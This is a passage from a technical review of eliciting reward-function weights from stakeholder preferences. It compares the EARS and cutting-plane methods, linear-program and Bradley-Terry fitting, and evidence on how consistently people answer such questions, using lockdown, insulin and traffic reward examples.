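The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. One could separate them by fitting weights for the raw variables to a large set of correctly ranked trajectories, without choosing any questions. If the fit were still poor, the variables would be the cause.

### What a weighted sum can express

Both central papers define the reward as a weighted sum of features. Shi and Knox say they use this form partly because it is easy to interpret and because their method for narrowing down the weights only works with it. They also argue that the features themselves can contain any nonlinearity. In his slides, Knox advises designers to try a linear form and "stubbornly try to make it work".

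The other lockdown reward, r1, is a good test because one of its penalties depends on two things happening together. It has all the terms of r2 plus this one, which applies when the city goes up a stage:

> −10 × ((0.5% − share of people infected, critically ill or dead the day before) / 0.5%)², or zero if that share is 0.5% or more

Tightening when nobody is infected costs 10, as much as 100 days at stage 4. At a share of 0.25% it costs 2.5. (Since the dead stay in the count, the penalty disappears for good once 0.5% of the population has died, which is probably not what a health officer would want.)

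In each of two 20-day plans, nobody is infected for the first ten days and 1% of people are infected for the last ten. The same number of people are critically ill in both plans.

| | Goes up to stage 1 | Returns to stage 0 | Extra penalty in r1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan A | day 15 | day 18 | 0 |
| Plan B | day 5 | day 8 | −10 |

The plans have the same total infections and total illness, and each has three days at stage 1 and two stage changes. Any weighted sum of these totals therefore gives them the same return, while r1 gives plan A a return 10 higher than the other plan's. The totals don't record whether the tightening and the infections happened at the same time.

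The solution is to make the combination a feature. With a feature for "tightened while few people were infected", r1 becomes an exact weighted sum of four features, so a linear reward can express r1 if somebody thinks of that feature in advance. In one experiment, a language model was given a summary of r1 and wrote the kind of instructions a stakeholder might give, including a specific warning against tightening when infections are low. A real health officer might not think of this until she had watched a policy do it. EARS scored lower on r1 than on r2, possibly because it sometimes missed this feature or got its shape wrong, although other differences between the rewards could also explain the gap.

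There is a general test for whether separate quantities are enough, which uses gambles. Suppose the city faces one of these:

- **Gamble 1:** an even chance of 0.2% critically ill with no restrictions, or 1% critically ill at stage 4.
- **Gamble 2:** an even chance of 0.2% critically ill at stage 4, or 1% critically ill with no restrictions.

The two gambles have the same probabilities for illness levels and for stages, and differ only in how they pair levels with stages. Under r2, both have an expected return of about −21.1 over 192 days, excluding the penalty for changing stage. A health officer might still prefer gamble 1, because gamble 2 could result in many critically ill people and no restrictions, which would look like negligence.

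In decision analysis, a person's preferences satisfy additive independence if she is indifferent between any two gambles like these, where the levels of each quantity have the same probabilities and only the way they are combined differs. If her preferences don't satisfy this condition, no sum of separate scores for illness and restrictions can match them, and the designer needs a feature for the combination, as with r1. Checking the condition takes a few questions and no environment data, so it makes sense to do it before fitting any weights.

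A weighted sum of totals requires more than passing the test. The health officer must also be indifferent between 60 days of strict lockdown and an even chance of 0 or 120 days, other things being equal. She might prefer the certain 60 days because she fears that businesses would not survive 120. A feature that only counts lockdown days can't represent this preference. The reward would have to depend on how many days of lockdown had already passed, so that it could penalise later days more.

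A Markov reward function depends only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. Some reasonable preferences don't fit this form. Suppose a city can respond to a wave of infections with either curfews or school closures, and the health officer wants it to use the same measure in two successive waves so that people know the rules. If the city's recorded situation between the waves is the same whichever measure it used, a Markov reward function can't express this preference.

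If the city imposes curfews in the second wave, she would rather it had imposed them in the first too, so the rewards from the first wave must add up to more for curfews than for closures. If the city orders closures in the second wave, the same reasoning means the rewards from the first wave must add up to more for closures. Those rewards can't depend on what the city does later, so no Markov reward function can satisfy both requirements.

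The designer can fix this by adding the measure used in the first wave to the recorded situation, so that the reward can penalize a different choice in the second wave. r2 already uses a small piece of history, the previous stage, to penalize changes. The lockdown feature could likewise use a running count of strict days. In each case, the designer has to know which part of the history matters before writing the feature.

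### Thresholds and catastrophes

A feature can easily include a threshold. One insulin reward subtracts a fixed penalty for every step with blood sugar below 70 mg/dL, and one traffic reward penalizes following the car ahead by less than a second. Comparisons can then determine how bad it is to cross the threshold, but they can't change where it is. The insulin feature also treats readings of 69 and 45 as equally bad. A designer who isn't sure about a threshold can include several, say at 55, 70 and 80, and use the weights to see which ones matter, though each threshold adds another weight to find.

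Catastrophes are harder because their weights can overwhelm the other reward terms. Both insulin rewards subtract ten trillion if the patient dies. In the one that counts low readings, each low reading subtracts about 0.13, so low blood sugar throughout the 5,760 steps would subtract about 740. An extra one-in-ten-billion chance of death lowers the expected reward by 1,000. A difference in the risk of death that is far too small for any doctor to estimate can therefore outweigh constant low blood sugar, and the other terms affect the choice only between treatments with almost exactly the same risk of death.

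The weight should be much smaller for a doctor who accepts tiny risks for large benefits. If a doctor thinks that no saving justifies any added risk of death, no finite weight is large enough, because a small enough risk will always have an expected penalty below the saving. If she means this literally, the designer has to put the limit outside the reward, for instance by rejecting any policy whose risk exceeds a fixed level that she chooses.

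The traffic reward with a following-distance penalty, also called r1, gives 0 instead of its usual score on a step with a collision. The usual score combines a positive term for speeds near the target with penalties for tailgating and harsh acceleration, so it can be negative. In slow, jerky traffic, a crash therefore scores higher than driving on.

In the accompanying description of what a stakeholder might want, "the attempt counts for nothing" after a collision. This reward doesn't achieve that either, because the car keeps all the reward it earned before the collision. To cancel that reward, the program would have to store the total and subtract it.

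### Missing features and outcomes that nobody records

A list of features can seem complete but leave out something important. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) calls this feature under-specification. For example, a robot watering a plant may need a feature for how far the can is from the best pouring height. The paper's method, ALGAE, alternates between looking for missing features and fitting a reward that explains the user's behaviour. It recovered missing features, and its trajectories matched users' true rewards better than those of several other methods. But ALGAE works from demonstrations, so it can check its features against actual behaviour.

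Questions about imagined trajectories are much worse at exposing a missing feature, because they describe each trajectory only by the features already on the list. If the list has no feature for tightening when few people are infected, the health officer sees the number of stage changes and the total infections, but not when the changes happened. She may ignore the timing or assume that the city tightened for good reason. Either way, some set of weights can fit her answers perfectly. If no weights fit, a feature may be missing or she may have made a mistake.

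A recording would show her the timing even if nobody had listed it. With imagined trajectories, the designer's simplest remedy is to ask what else she would need to know before choosing. If she replies "when did they tighten?", the designer has found the missing feature. This takes little effort, but it works only if she notices that something is missing.

She may also name something that no sensor records, such as loneliness during a lockdown. EARS would discard it in the second step of its conversation. The weight on strict stages can partly account for loneliness, since people are lonelier on average when restrictions are strict. But the reward would not reflect differences in isolation between two policies with the same stages, for instance if only one allows visits to care homes.

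A reward can sometimes include outcomes that the agent doesn't observe. A simulator tracks the true number of infections, so the reward used for training in it can depend on that number even if the agent sees only noisy test results. For loneliness, the city could run a monthly survey and add the result to the reward on the day it arrives, adding nothing on other days. The agent could learn from this, although more slowly than from a daily measurement. The unsolved problems listed in Knox's slides include valued outcomes that the learning system can't measure.

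## Choosing the questions and fitting the weights

After listing the features, the designer still needs their weights. In both central papers, the weights come from asking the stakeholder to choose between made-up outcomes. The simplest case has two features, so there is only one number to find.

### Halving a single trade-off

Suppose 1% of the population will be critically ill for 100 days. How many days at stage 4 would the health officer accept to prevent that? Under r2 the answer is 100. The designer doesn't know the health officer's answer, but guesses that it lies between 0 and 1,024.

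The first question uses the midpoint. Would she rather have the illness with no restrictions, or 512 days at stage 4 with nobody critically ill? If she picks the illness, her figure is below 512, and the next question uses 256 days. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers reduce its width from 1,024 days to 1. If her true figure is 100.5, the first four answers reduce the range to 64–128 and the next six reduce it to 100–101. No method can guarantee this precision with fewer questions, because nine either-or answers can distinguish only 512 cases. (If 512 days of lockdown is hard to picture, the designer can divide both sides of the question by ten, which makes no difference to a weighted sum.)

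The method is efficient because its questions never return to values that earlier answers ruled out, but this also means that it can't correct a wrong answer. Suppose she misreads the fourth question, which is about 64 days, and picks the illness when she meant the lockdown. The range becomes 0–64 instead of 64–128. She answers the remaining six questions correctly, choosing the upper half of the range each time, and ends with 63–64. This is about 37 days too low, but none of her ten answers contradicts another.

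The only clue is that her last six answers all point upwards. If her figure were equally likely to be anywhere in the range, this would happen one time in 64, so a designer who notices the run might check by asking about 80 days. A figure above 1,024 would produce a similar run, so the check also catches a starting range that was too narrow.

Mistakes on close calls affect the result much less. If she wrongly picks the illness when the question is about 100 days, the result is 99–100, about one day too low.

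### Several weights at once

Only the ratios between the three features' weights matter, so there are two numbers to find. A point-day is 1% of the population being critically ill for one day, and a strict day is one day at stage 4 (r2 counts a day at stage 2 as 0.35 strict days). Let *a* be the number of strict days that are as bad as one point-day, and *c* the number that are as bad as one change of stage. In r2, *a* is 1 and *c* is 0.2.

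Every set of weights is then a point on a chart, with *a* along the bottom and *c* up the side. A question divides the chart with a straight line on which the two options are equally good, and the answer rules out all the points on one side. Here are four questions, with the answers of someone who agrees with r2:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Choice | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 point-days of illness | 20 strict days | illness | *a* < 2 |
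| 20 point-days of illness | 10 strict days | strict days | *a* > 0.5 |
| 20 changes of stage | 10 strict days | changes | *c* < 0.5 |
| 100 changes of stage | 10 strict days | strict days | *c* > 0.1 |

The answers limit the possible weights to a rectangle. Comparing illness directly with changes of stage would give a slanted line. For example, comparing 10 point-days of illness with 30 changes would give the line *c* = *a*/3.

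The general version uses the same idea. If Φ is the list of a trajectory's feature totals and w is the list of weights, the return is w · Φ, which is each total multiplied by its weight and added up. Two trajectories have equal returns when w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0, and the weights that satisfy this equation form a plane through the origin (or its equivalent in more dimensions). Each answer rules out the weights on one side of the plane for that pair. The weights consistent with every answer form the feasible weight region, which is always convex, meaning that any average of two sets of weights in the region is also in the region.

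The rectangle is still too large to rank the two plans from the first section. The open city has 76.8 more point-days of illness than the moderate lockdown, and the lockdown has 67.9 more strict days. The lockdown therefore ranks higher if *a* is above 0.88 and lower if it is below, and the four answers allow values on both sides.

### Fitting to answers without mistakes

If the answers contain no mistakes, finding weights that agree with them is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of constraints. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this one:

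> Find w such that:
>
> w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≥ ε for every pair where the stakeholder preferred trajectory 1
>
> w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) ≤ −ε for every pair where the stakeholder preferred trajectory 2
>
> w · (Φ₁ − Φ₂) = 0 for every pair that the stakeholder rated equal
>
> each weight is between −1 and 1

The tolerance ε is 0.0001. Without it, setting every weight to zero would satisfy all the constraints and produce a useless reward of zero everywhere.

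The paper prints the second constraint with ε instead of −ε, which looks like a mistake. As printed, the constraint would allow weights that give trajectory 1 a slightly higher return when the stakeholder preferred trajectory 2. If she preferred trajectory 2 in every pair, all-zero weights would again satisfy the constraints. The appendix describes ε as the tolerance that makes each inequality strict, which requires the minus sign.

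The slip may come from the method's source. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar program in which ε has the opposite purpose. There it is an allowance for error, so the rejected trajectory may score up to ε more than the chosen one. With that meaning, the printed second constraint is correct and the first should have −ε. Kim and colleagues include the allowance because people sometimes contradict themselves, and a program that minimises the error on contradictory answers may return zero weights. They suggest starting with a large allowance and reducing it until no useful reward is left.

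A strict tolerance can also exclude the right weights if they differ enormously in size. One of the insulin rewards subtracts ten trillion for a death and 0.32 per unit of insulin. Scaling the weight on death down to 1 makes the weight on insulin about 0.00000000000003. Two treatments that the patient survives would then differ in return by far less than 0.0001, so the program would reject these weights as soon as a doctor preferred one of the treatments. Any weights it did accept would make death less bad, relative to insulin, than the reward intends. (The simulated stakeholders in the experiments used a rescaled approximation of this reward, which may have been less extreme.)

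Even with the right sign, the program usually has many solutions, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. In the lockdown example, *a* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.4 would satisfy all four answers, and so would *a* = 1.9 and *c* = 0.15, but the two solutions rank the open city and the moderate lockdown in opposite orders. Solvers often return a corner of the region of solutions, where the weights barely satisfy some of the answers, so a point near the middle seems safer.

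Kim and colleagues choose among the remaining rewards by maximising the gap in return between an expert's behaviour and some clearly worse behaviour, such as acting at random. This method requires recordings of behaviour. Without them, the designer can still check whether the choice matters for a given pair of trajectories by computing the lowest and highest return difference that any weights in the region give. If both have the same sign, all the remaining weights rank the pair the same way.

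### Fitting to noisy answers

The alternative is to assume that people make mistakes, and that they make more of them when the options are close. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a formula, where R₁ and R₂ are the returns of the two trajectories:

> P(prefers trajectory 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

Under r2, the moderate lockdown's return is 0.89 higher than the open city's, so the model predicts that she would choose the lockdown 71% of the time. If the difference were 5, the model would predict that she would choose the better trajectory more than 99% of the time.

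To fit the weights, a program looks for those that make the actual answers most probable. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, added up over all the questions:

> loss = −Σ [ y log P(prefers trajectory 1) + (1 − y) log P(prefers trajectory 2) ]

Here y is 1 if she preferred trajectory 1, 0 if she preferred trajectory 2 and ½ if she rated them equal. The EARS paper makes a second slip here by defining the labels the other way round but using this same formula. Taken literally, that would fit a reward that ranks trajectories in reverse order. A similar formula in the appendix uses the correct labels, and the method's high scores suggest that the code does too.

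The two methods treat contradictory answers differently. Suppose she answers the same question ten times and picks trajectory 1 eight times. The linear program has no solution, since the return difference can't be both positive and negative. The Bradley-Terry fit sets the difference to log(8/2), or about 1.39, the value at which she would pick trajectory 1 in 80% of her answers. The fit therefore uses her inconsistency to estimate how much better trajectory 1 is.

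This also means that the scale of the weights affects the fit, although it doesn't affect how the reward ranks trajectories. Multiplying r2 by 100 raises the difference between the two lockdown plans to 89, so the model would predict that she never chooses the open city. A larger scale represents a more consistent person. If a set of weights reproduces all her answers, doubling them always improves the fit, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow until the program stops. This growth is harmless if the ratios between the weights have stopped changing by then.

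The model is less robust to careless slips. If the fitted weights put trajectory 1 ahead by 10 and she clicks on trajectory 2 by accident, that answer adds 10 to the loss. An answer about two equally good trajectories adds 0.69. A slip on an obvious question can therefore affect the weights more than a dozen answers about closely matched trajectories.

Kim and colleagues argue that a linear program is more robust because it doesn't assume a particular pattern of mistakes. They tested theirs on small random problems with ten situations and two actions, and as they added comparisons, its error fell faster than a Bradley-Terry method's. But the simulated person always chose the trajectory with the higher return, which suits a linear program, so the result is more relevant to very consistent respondents than to tired ones.

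### How EARS picks a question

EARS repeats the same steps for every question:

1. The program draws a batch of imagined trajectories. It picks each feature's total at random from the range that the language models guessed, with every value equally likely.
2. It keeps only pairs that differ in at most two features and sets all the other features to zero in both trajectories.
3. It scores each pair by how much the candidate rewards disagree about it.
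4. It asks about the pair with the highest score, adds the answer to the data and refits.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues limit the pairs to two features because they expect such pairs to be easier to think about. In principle two features are enough, since *n* weights have only *n* − 1 independent ratios and each ratio involves two features.

For noisy answers, the candidate rewards are ten small neural networks, all trained on the answers so far. Each network predicts the probability that the stakeholder prefers trajectory 1, and the score is the variance of the ten predictions. If five networks predict 90% and five predict 10%, the variance is 0.16. If all ten predict 50%, it is zero, which makes sense because the answer wouldn't help to choose between the networks. One weakness is that some questions may settle disagreements about things the final reward can't express, because the networks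 can represent curves and combinations of features, while the final reward is a weighted sum.

For noiseless answers, the candidates are all the weights in the feasible region. For each pair, the program computes the lowest and highest return differences that these weights produce. If the lowest is negative and the highest is positive, the pair is contested, and its score is the highest minus the lowest. Otherwise, its score is zero.

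This score depends on the size of the disagreement and ignores how evenly the pair divides the region. Take the rectangle from the lockdown example and two possible questions, with all returns measured in strict days:

| Question | Return difference across the region | Score | Smaller side of the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 point-days of illness or 51 strict days | −1 to 149 | 150 | 0.7% |
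| 10 point-days of illness or 12.5 strict days | −7.5 to 7.5 | 15 | 50% |

EARS would ask the first question because its score is ten times as high. Almost all the remaining weights imply that she'll choose the strict days, and if she does, her answer rules out less than 1% of the rectangle. The second question would rule out half of it whichever option she chose. Scoring each pair by the smaller of its two extremes would rank the second question higher, at 7.5 against 1 for the first. The paper doesn't report how often EARS asks such lopsided questions, but they could be one reason it asks so many.

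Dividing the candidate weights evenly isn't enough either. Some earlier methods picked the question with the largest expected reduction in the set of plausible weights, taking noise into account. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out that comparing two identical trajectories is an optimal question by this measure. Each answer has a 50% chance under every candidate, so the formula counts either answer as removing half of the candidates, even though it contains no information.

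The paper proposes maximising information gain instead. The best question is one whose answer is hard to predict overall but can be predicted confidently from any one candidate reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compares the two approaches by asking each participant 15 questions of each type. Several of the older approach's questions showed trajectories that participants couldn't tell apart, while information gain avoided such questions.

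### Cutting through the centre

Shi and Knox construct each question instead of searching through random ones. Their region starts as a box in which every weight lies between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 if some weights may be negative. They then repeat four steps:

1. Find a centre of the region.
2. Choose a plane that passes through the centre and the origin.
3. Make up two trajectories whose totals differ in the direction at right angles to the plane, and scale the difference up or down until the numbers are meaningful to the person answering.
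4. Keep the side of the plane that agrees with the answer.

They suggest using the analytic centre, the point where the product of the distances to all the walls is largest. In the rectangle, this is the middle, at *a* = 1.25 and *c* = 0.3. The second question in the table above, 10 point-days or 12.5 strict days, passes through it. When answers are hard to get, they recommend the volumetric centre, which is harder to define but removes more of the region per question.

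Neither centre guarantees an exact halving. The best-known guarantee is a standard theorem that any plane through a convex region's centre of gravity leaves at least about 37% of the volume on each side. *From Cutting Planes Algorithms to Compression Schemes and Active Learning* (2015) recommends the centre of gravity for this reason. That centre is hard to compute when there are many weights, so most methods approximate it or use something easier.

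With three or more weights, many planes pass through the centre, and the choice between them matters. In the rectangle, the designer could halve the area by asking about illness (10 point-days or 12.5 strict days) or about changes of stage (10 changes or 3 strict days). But if she asked only about changes, ten answers would shrink the rectangle to a thousandth of its area and *a* could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 2.

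Shi and Knox don't specify which plane to use. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, give a rule for a similar method, which they use to learn how people weigh six outcomes of a transplant system. They estimate the direction in which the region extends furthest from the centre, then cut across that direction. In the rectangle, that means asking about illness first, because *a* has a range of 1.5 and *c* has a range of only 0.4.

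### How many questions it takes

According to Shi and Knox, the number of answers their method needs grows at most in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of weights and κ = nR/ε. R is the radius of the starting box and ε is the acceptable error. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1, the logarithm is to base 2 and R is 1, an error of 0.01 takes about 25 answers for three weights and 100 for ten. Halving the error then adds only about one answer per weight.

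Zilberstein and colleagues dispute the guarantee, stating that the analytic-centre method has no upper limit on the number of questions needed to reach a given error in the weights. The reason may be that the usual guarantees are about volume, and a region can have a tiny volume while remaining long and thin, like the rectangle. A designer can still measure the region's longest dimension after each answer and stop when it is short enough, but she can't tell the health officer in advance how many questions that will take.

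To guarantee a limit on the expected number of questions, the program switches to a different method after at most 30 questions. It lists candidate weights, spaced closely enough that at least one is near any possible answer. It then turns a random sample of them into outcomes, which the person ranks by comparing pairs. The ranking implies that many other candidates can't be the best, and on average the program can discard at least half of the list per round. The resulting limit grows faster than n log κ. Any method provably needs a number of answers at least proportional to d log(1/ε), where d is the number of outcomes.

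In simulations with six weights, the centre method took up to about 50 questions and the discarding method took over 100. Combining them took fewer than either alone. Choosing questions at random didn't reach the target within 250 questions. With 26 real participants, the combined method took 39.8 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74.

Zilberstein and colleagues also tried a method that halves one trade-off at a time, much like the search for the 100.5 days. It needed about as few questions as the combined method when the answers were perfect. When they added random errors to close calls, it lost the most accuracy of all the methods, and the combined method had 30% less error.

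The main EARS results use 1,000 noiseless or 2,000 noisy answers. The stakeholders were simulated, so extra answers took no human effort, and the paper aimed to show that imagined trajectories work rather than to find the minimum number of answers. Still, the gap between 40 and 1,000 answers is large enough that a designer who wants to ask real people should probably take the features from EARS and the questions from one of the centre methods.

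Some of these questions may be unnecessary. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) examines how errors in the weights affect a robot's path. Many different weights lead to the same best path, so there is no need to ask questions that only distinguish between them. A designer who could compute the best policy for each set of weights would know when to stop asking. Without rollouts or a model she can't, so she has to aim for precise weights and accept that some of the precision won't matter.

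### Why mistakes don't show

Shi and Knox list consistency among the benefits of their method. Since every cut goes through the inside of the region, the answers are "guaranteed to be consistent and conflict-free", so the designer doesn't need a procedure for resolving contradictions.

The guarantee is correct, but it holds for any answers, because some weights remain on whichever side the stakeholder chooses. Someone who tossed a coin for every question would also end up with a small, conflict-free region, so the absence of conflict is no evidence that the weights are right.

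Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that a single false answer permanently removes the true reward from the region, because later cuts can only make the region smaller. If a careful person has a 5% chance of answering each question wrongly, the chance of at least one false answer in 25 questions is 72%.

If the health officer in the lockdown example agrees with r2 but clicks on the wrong option in the first question, the program records that *a* is above 2, when it is really 1. She answers every later question correctly, which pushes *a* down towards 2 until the program stops at, say, 2.03. The final reward then penalises illness about twice as heavily as it should.

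The designer can discover a mistake only by asking a question whose answer the region already implies. With *a* at 2.03, 10 point-days of illness are as bad as 20.3 strict days, so the health officer should prefer 15 strict days to the illness. When she picks the illness instead, the designer knows that something is wrong. A sensible next step is to repeat the questions whose lines form the edges of the final region, since a false answer tends to leave the region right next to that question's line. Here, repeating the question at *a* = 2 would fix the problem.

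If all the answers were right, such checks don't make the weights more precise, so an efficient method never includes them. But they can also reveal that no weighted sum of the listed features fits her preferences, which contested questions alone never would. Five or ten checks at the end seem well worth the effort.

The noiseless version of EARS has the same blind spot because it also picks contested pairs. If none of the pairs it has drawn is contested, however, it asks about the one with the widest spread, and a surprising answer would leave the linear program without a solution.

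Other methods are meant to tolerate mistakes rather than find them. Zilberstein and colleagues can keep weights that disagree with an answer by a small margin, which protects against errors on close calls but not against a misread question. Xie and colleagues handle both kinds of error by collecting answers in batches and allowing for a certain share of false ones. With ten answers and an allowance of 20%, they keep any weights that agree with at least eight, so the true weights are kept as long as no more than two answers are false. The drawbacks are that each batch rules out fewer weights and that the designer has to guess how many mistakes to allow for.

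### What the guessed ranges do

The ranges from which EARS draws its imagined trajectories can also determine how much can be learned from the answers. Suppose the language models estimate a range of 0 to 1 at every step for both the share of people critically ill and the strictness of the restrictions (0 at stage 0, 1 at stage 4). With r2's weights of 10 and 0.1, illness can then change the return over 192 steps by up to 1,920, but strictness by at most 19.2.

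In a random pair, strictness matters more than illness only if the difference in illness is less than a hundredth of the difference in strictness. If the totals are drawn uniformly from the same range, the chance of this is 2/3 × 1/100 − 1/6 × 1/100², or about 0.7%. In half of those cases, the same trajectory is better on both counts, so strictness changes the answer in only about one pair in 300, and a stakeholder who didn't care about restrictions would give the same answers to the other 299.

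If the models instead estimate that at most 1% of the population is critically ill at any time, the illness total runs from 0 to 1.92. Each feature can then change the return by up to 19.2, and strictness matters more than illness in half of all pairs. With the same weights, the questions now measure the trade-off far better.

EARS selects its questions instead of asking them at random, which should help. Once the answers show that illness matters much more than strictness, the only pairs still in doubt are those with nearly equal illness, and EARS looks for these. But it can only select such pairs if it draws them in the first place. With the wide ranges, only about 1 in 200 random pairs differing in illness and strictness would help to tell whether the ratio is closer to 50 or to 200. The two-feature limit helps with the rest of the reward, because questions that compare strictness with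 changes of stage leave illness out. EARS did recover r2 well, so either the models' guessed ranges were sensible or the question selection compensated for bad ones.

Wide ranges can also make the simulated answers unrealistically reliable. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set the noise so that the simulated stakeholder picks the better of two recorded trajectories 90% of the time on average. Imagined trajectories from a much wider range differ by more than recorded ones, and under the Bradley-Terry model bigger differences mean fewer mistakes. A real person could therefore need to answer more questions than the experiments suggest.

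The centre methods depend less on guessed ranges, since they calculate which difference to ask about and then construct it, but badly chosen units still increase the number of questions they need. If illness is measured as a share of the population and its weight is 1, r2's weights are 0.01 for strictness and 0.002 for changes of stage. An error of 0.01 would then be too coarse to distinguish either weight from zero. Reducing the error to 0.0001 raises the estimated number of questions for three weights from 25 to 45. Measuring illness in point-days avoids this, because the weights become 1, 1 and 0.2.

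Before asking any questions, a designer who uses EARS can compare each feature's guessed range with values that have occurred or that an expert considers possible. After the first twenty or so answers, she can also check whether one feature alone predicts all of them. If it does, its range is probably too wide for the questions to measure the other features. Narrower ranges won't stop the program from combining totals that could never occur together. Preventing that takes a model of the environment.

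## Asking people, or a language model in their place

Nobody has yet tested EARS with human answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a program or a language model as the stakeholder, and they suggest a study with domain experts to find out whether people can reason about imagined trajectories.

The closest human evidence comes from research on kidney transplants. Researchers make up two patients, list a few facts about each, such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list, and ask people who should get the only available kidney. As in EARS, each case is a short list of quantities, and a program draws most of the values at random. But unlike these patients, who could exist, an imagined lockdown might combine totals that no epidemic could produce.

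### How long the questions take

A person who spent 30 seconds on each comparison would need 8 hours and 20 minutes for the 1,000 noiseless comparisons in the main EARS results, and twice as long for the 2,000 noisy ones.

People can answer faster than that. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 8 seconds per kidney question, so 1,000 questions would take a little over two hours. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), participants labelled 50 scenarios in 12 to 14 minutes on average, or about 15 seconds each, so 1,000 would take about four hours.

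Getting people to finish is harder. Boerstler and colleagues asked for 600 answers in ten sessions over two weeks. In their first study 17 of 30 people gave all 600, and in their second 29 of 82 did. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked for 300 answers in five sessions, and 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five. A health officer has a better reason to finish than a paid survey participant, but she probably has less time.

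Surveys usually ask far less of each person. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), 289 people each judged 28 pairs. Zilberstein and colleagues needed roughly 40 questions for six weights. At 30 seconds each, these would take about 20 minutes, so the burden seems acceptable if the method chooses its questions well.

### The same question on another day

In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, each session had 60 pairs of patients, and six of those pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and the facts so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. They analysed answers from the 52 people who gave at least 300.

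People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time will give two different answers about one time in four when asked twice. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time.

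Keswani and colleagues found similar rates with 404 people and eight facts per patient. People departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

People's consistency seems to depend more on how much the facts conflict than on how many differ. In the pairs that people answered most consistently in Keswani and colleagues' study, all eight facts differed, but seven favoured the same patient. People were less consistent when only four facts differed and two favoured each patient. Boerstler and colleagues also found that answers were less stable when a model of the person's own preferences rated the two patients as nearly equal. These unstable answers took longer, so haste isn't an obvious explanation.

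This casts some doubt on the EARS rule that a pair can differ in at most two features, a rule Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't test. Shorter lists are surely quicker to read, but any useful pair still requires a trade-off between the two features, and as the weights become more precise, the person answering is left to choose between options they value almost equally.

If 10 of the health officer's 25 questions are as hard as the controversial kidney pairs, there is a 78% chance that she answers at least one of them differently from usual. A wrong answer to a question where the options are nearly equal moves the weights only slightly, but such errors limit how precise the weights can become. Asking her to settle an exchange rate to within 1% is probably pointless if her answers vary by 20%.

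Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The figures below are averages for logistic regression, a standard way of fitting weights to choices.

| Models compared | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Two sessions of a simulated person who always follows the same rule | 89% |
| Two sessions of the same real person | 83% |
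| Two different real people | 78% |

Even the perfectly consistent rule doesn't reach 100%, because 60 answers aren't enough to recover it exactly. The gap between 89% and 83% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of people's inconsistency. It is slightly larger than the gap between comparing one person's two sessions and comparing two different people.

All of these participants were members of the public. Doctors who make such decisions regularly might be steadier, but neither study tested them.

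### Preferences that form during the questions

Some changes in people's answers may be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that people whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions. They may have been tired, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. The researchers couldn't tell which from the choices alone and recommend also collecting people's reasons.

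Blair and colleagues saw people's definitions change during a conversation. They asked 21 people to judge whether a simulated agent behaved "respectfully" while picking apples on a grid divided into orchards with different owners. After each person commented on a few examples, a language model suggested which features they seemed to be using and which others they might consider. Seven of the 21 revised their comments. In interviews, several said that the examples or suggestions had broadened their idea of respect.

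The conversation also helped a language model predict people's judgements. The model averaged 68% balanced accuracy with the reflective part of the conversation and 59% without it. Guessing would score 50%. But participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, so the model's suggestions could have influenced the labels as well as the predictions.

Changing preferences are a particular problem for methods that halve the range of possible weights with each answer, because the first answers rule out the most. If the health officer has never thought about trading illness against lockdown days, her first answer is probably her least considered. The designer could begin with ten practice questions, discard the answers, and repeat the first few real questions at the end. If an answer has changed, the designer should ask why before deciding which answer to keep.

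The amounts in a question can also influence the answer. Decision analysts know well that people who rate the importance of outcomes often take too little account of how much each outcome can vary. Suppose the health officer calls illness "twice as important" as restrictions when illness can vary by 100 point-days and restrictions by 100 strict days. A point-day is 1% of the population being critically ill for one day. One point-day is then as bad as two strict days. If she still says "twice as important" when illness can vary by 500 point-days and restrictions by the same 100 strict days, a point-day is worth only 0.4 strict days. This change reverses the ranking of the open city and the moderate lockdown.

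Comparing specific amounts avoids ratings of importance, but the range may still influence her answers. A simple check is to ask how many strict days she would accept in exchange for 10 point-days, and then for 100. If a weighted sum describes her preferences, she should accept ten times as many for 100. If she accepts only four times as many, she may be responding too little to the numbers, or she may find long lockdowns disproportionately bad. The second explanation calls for a different reward feature, so it is worth asking her which is true.

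### Judging the outcome or the decision

The fitting methods in the previous section assume that people compare total rewards, called partial returns when the question shows only part of a trajectory. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often judge how good the decisions were instead. It measures this by regret, the amount of reward lost compared with making the best available decisions.

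Suppose an agent is five steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people have no preference between them, although most people would presumably prefer the first.

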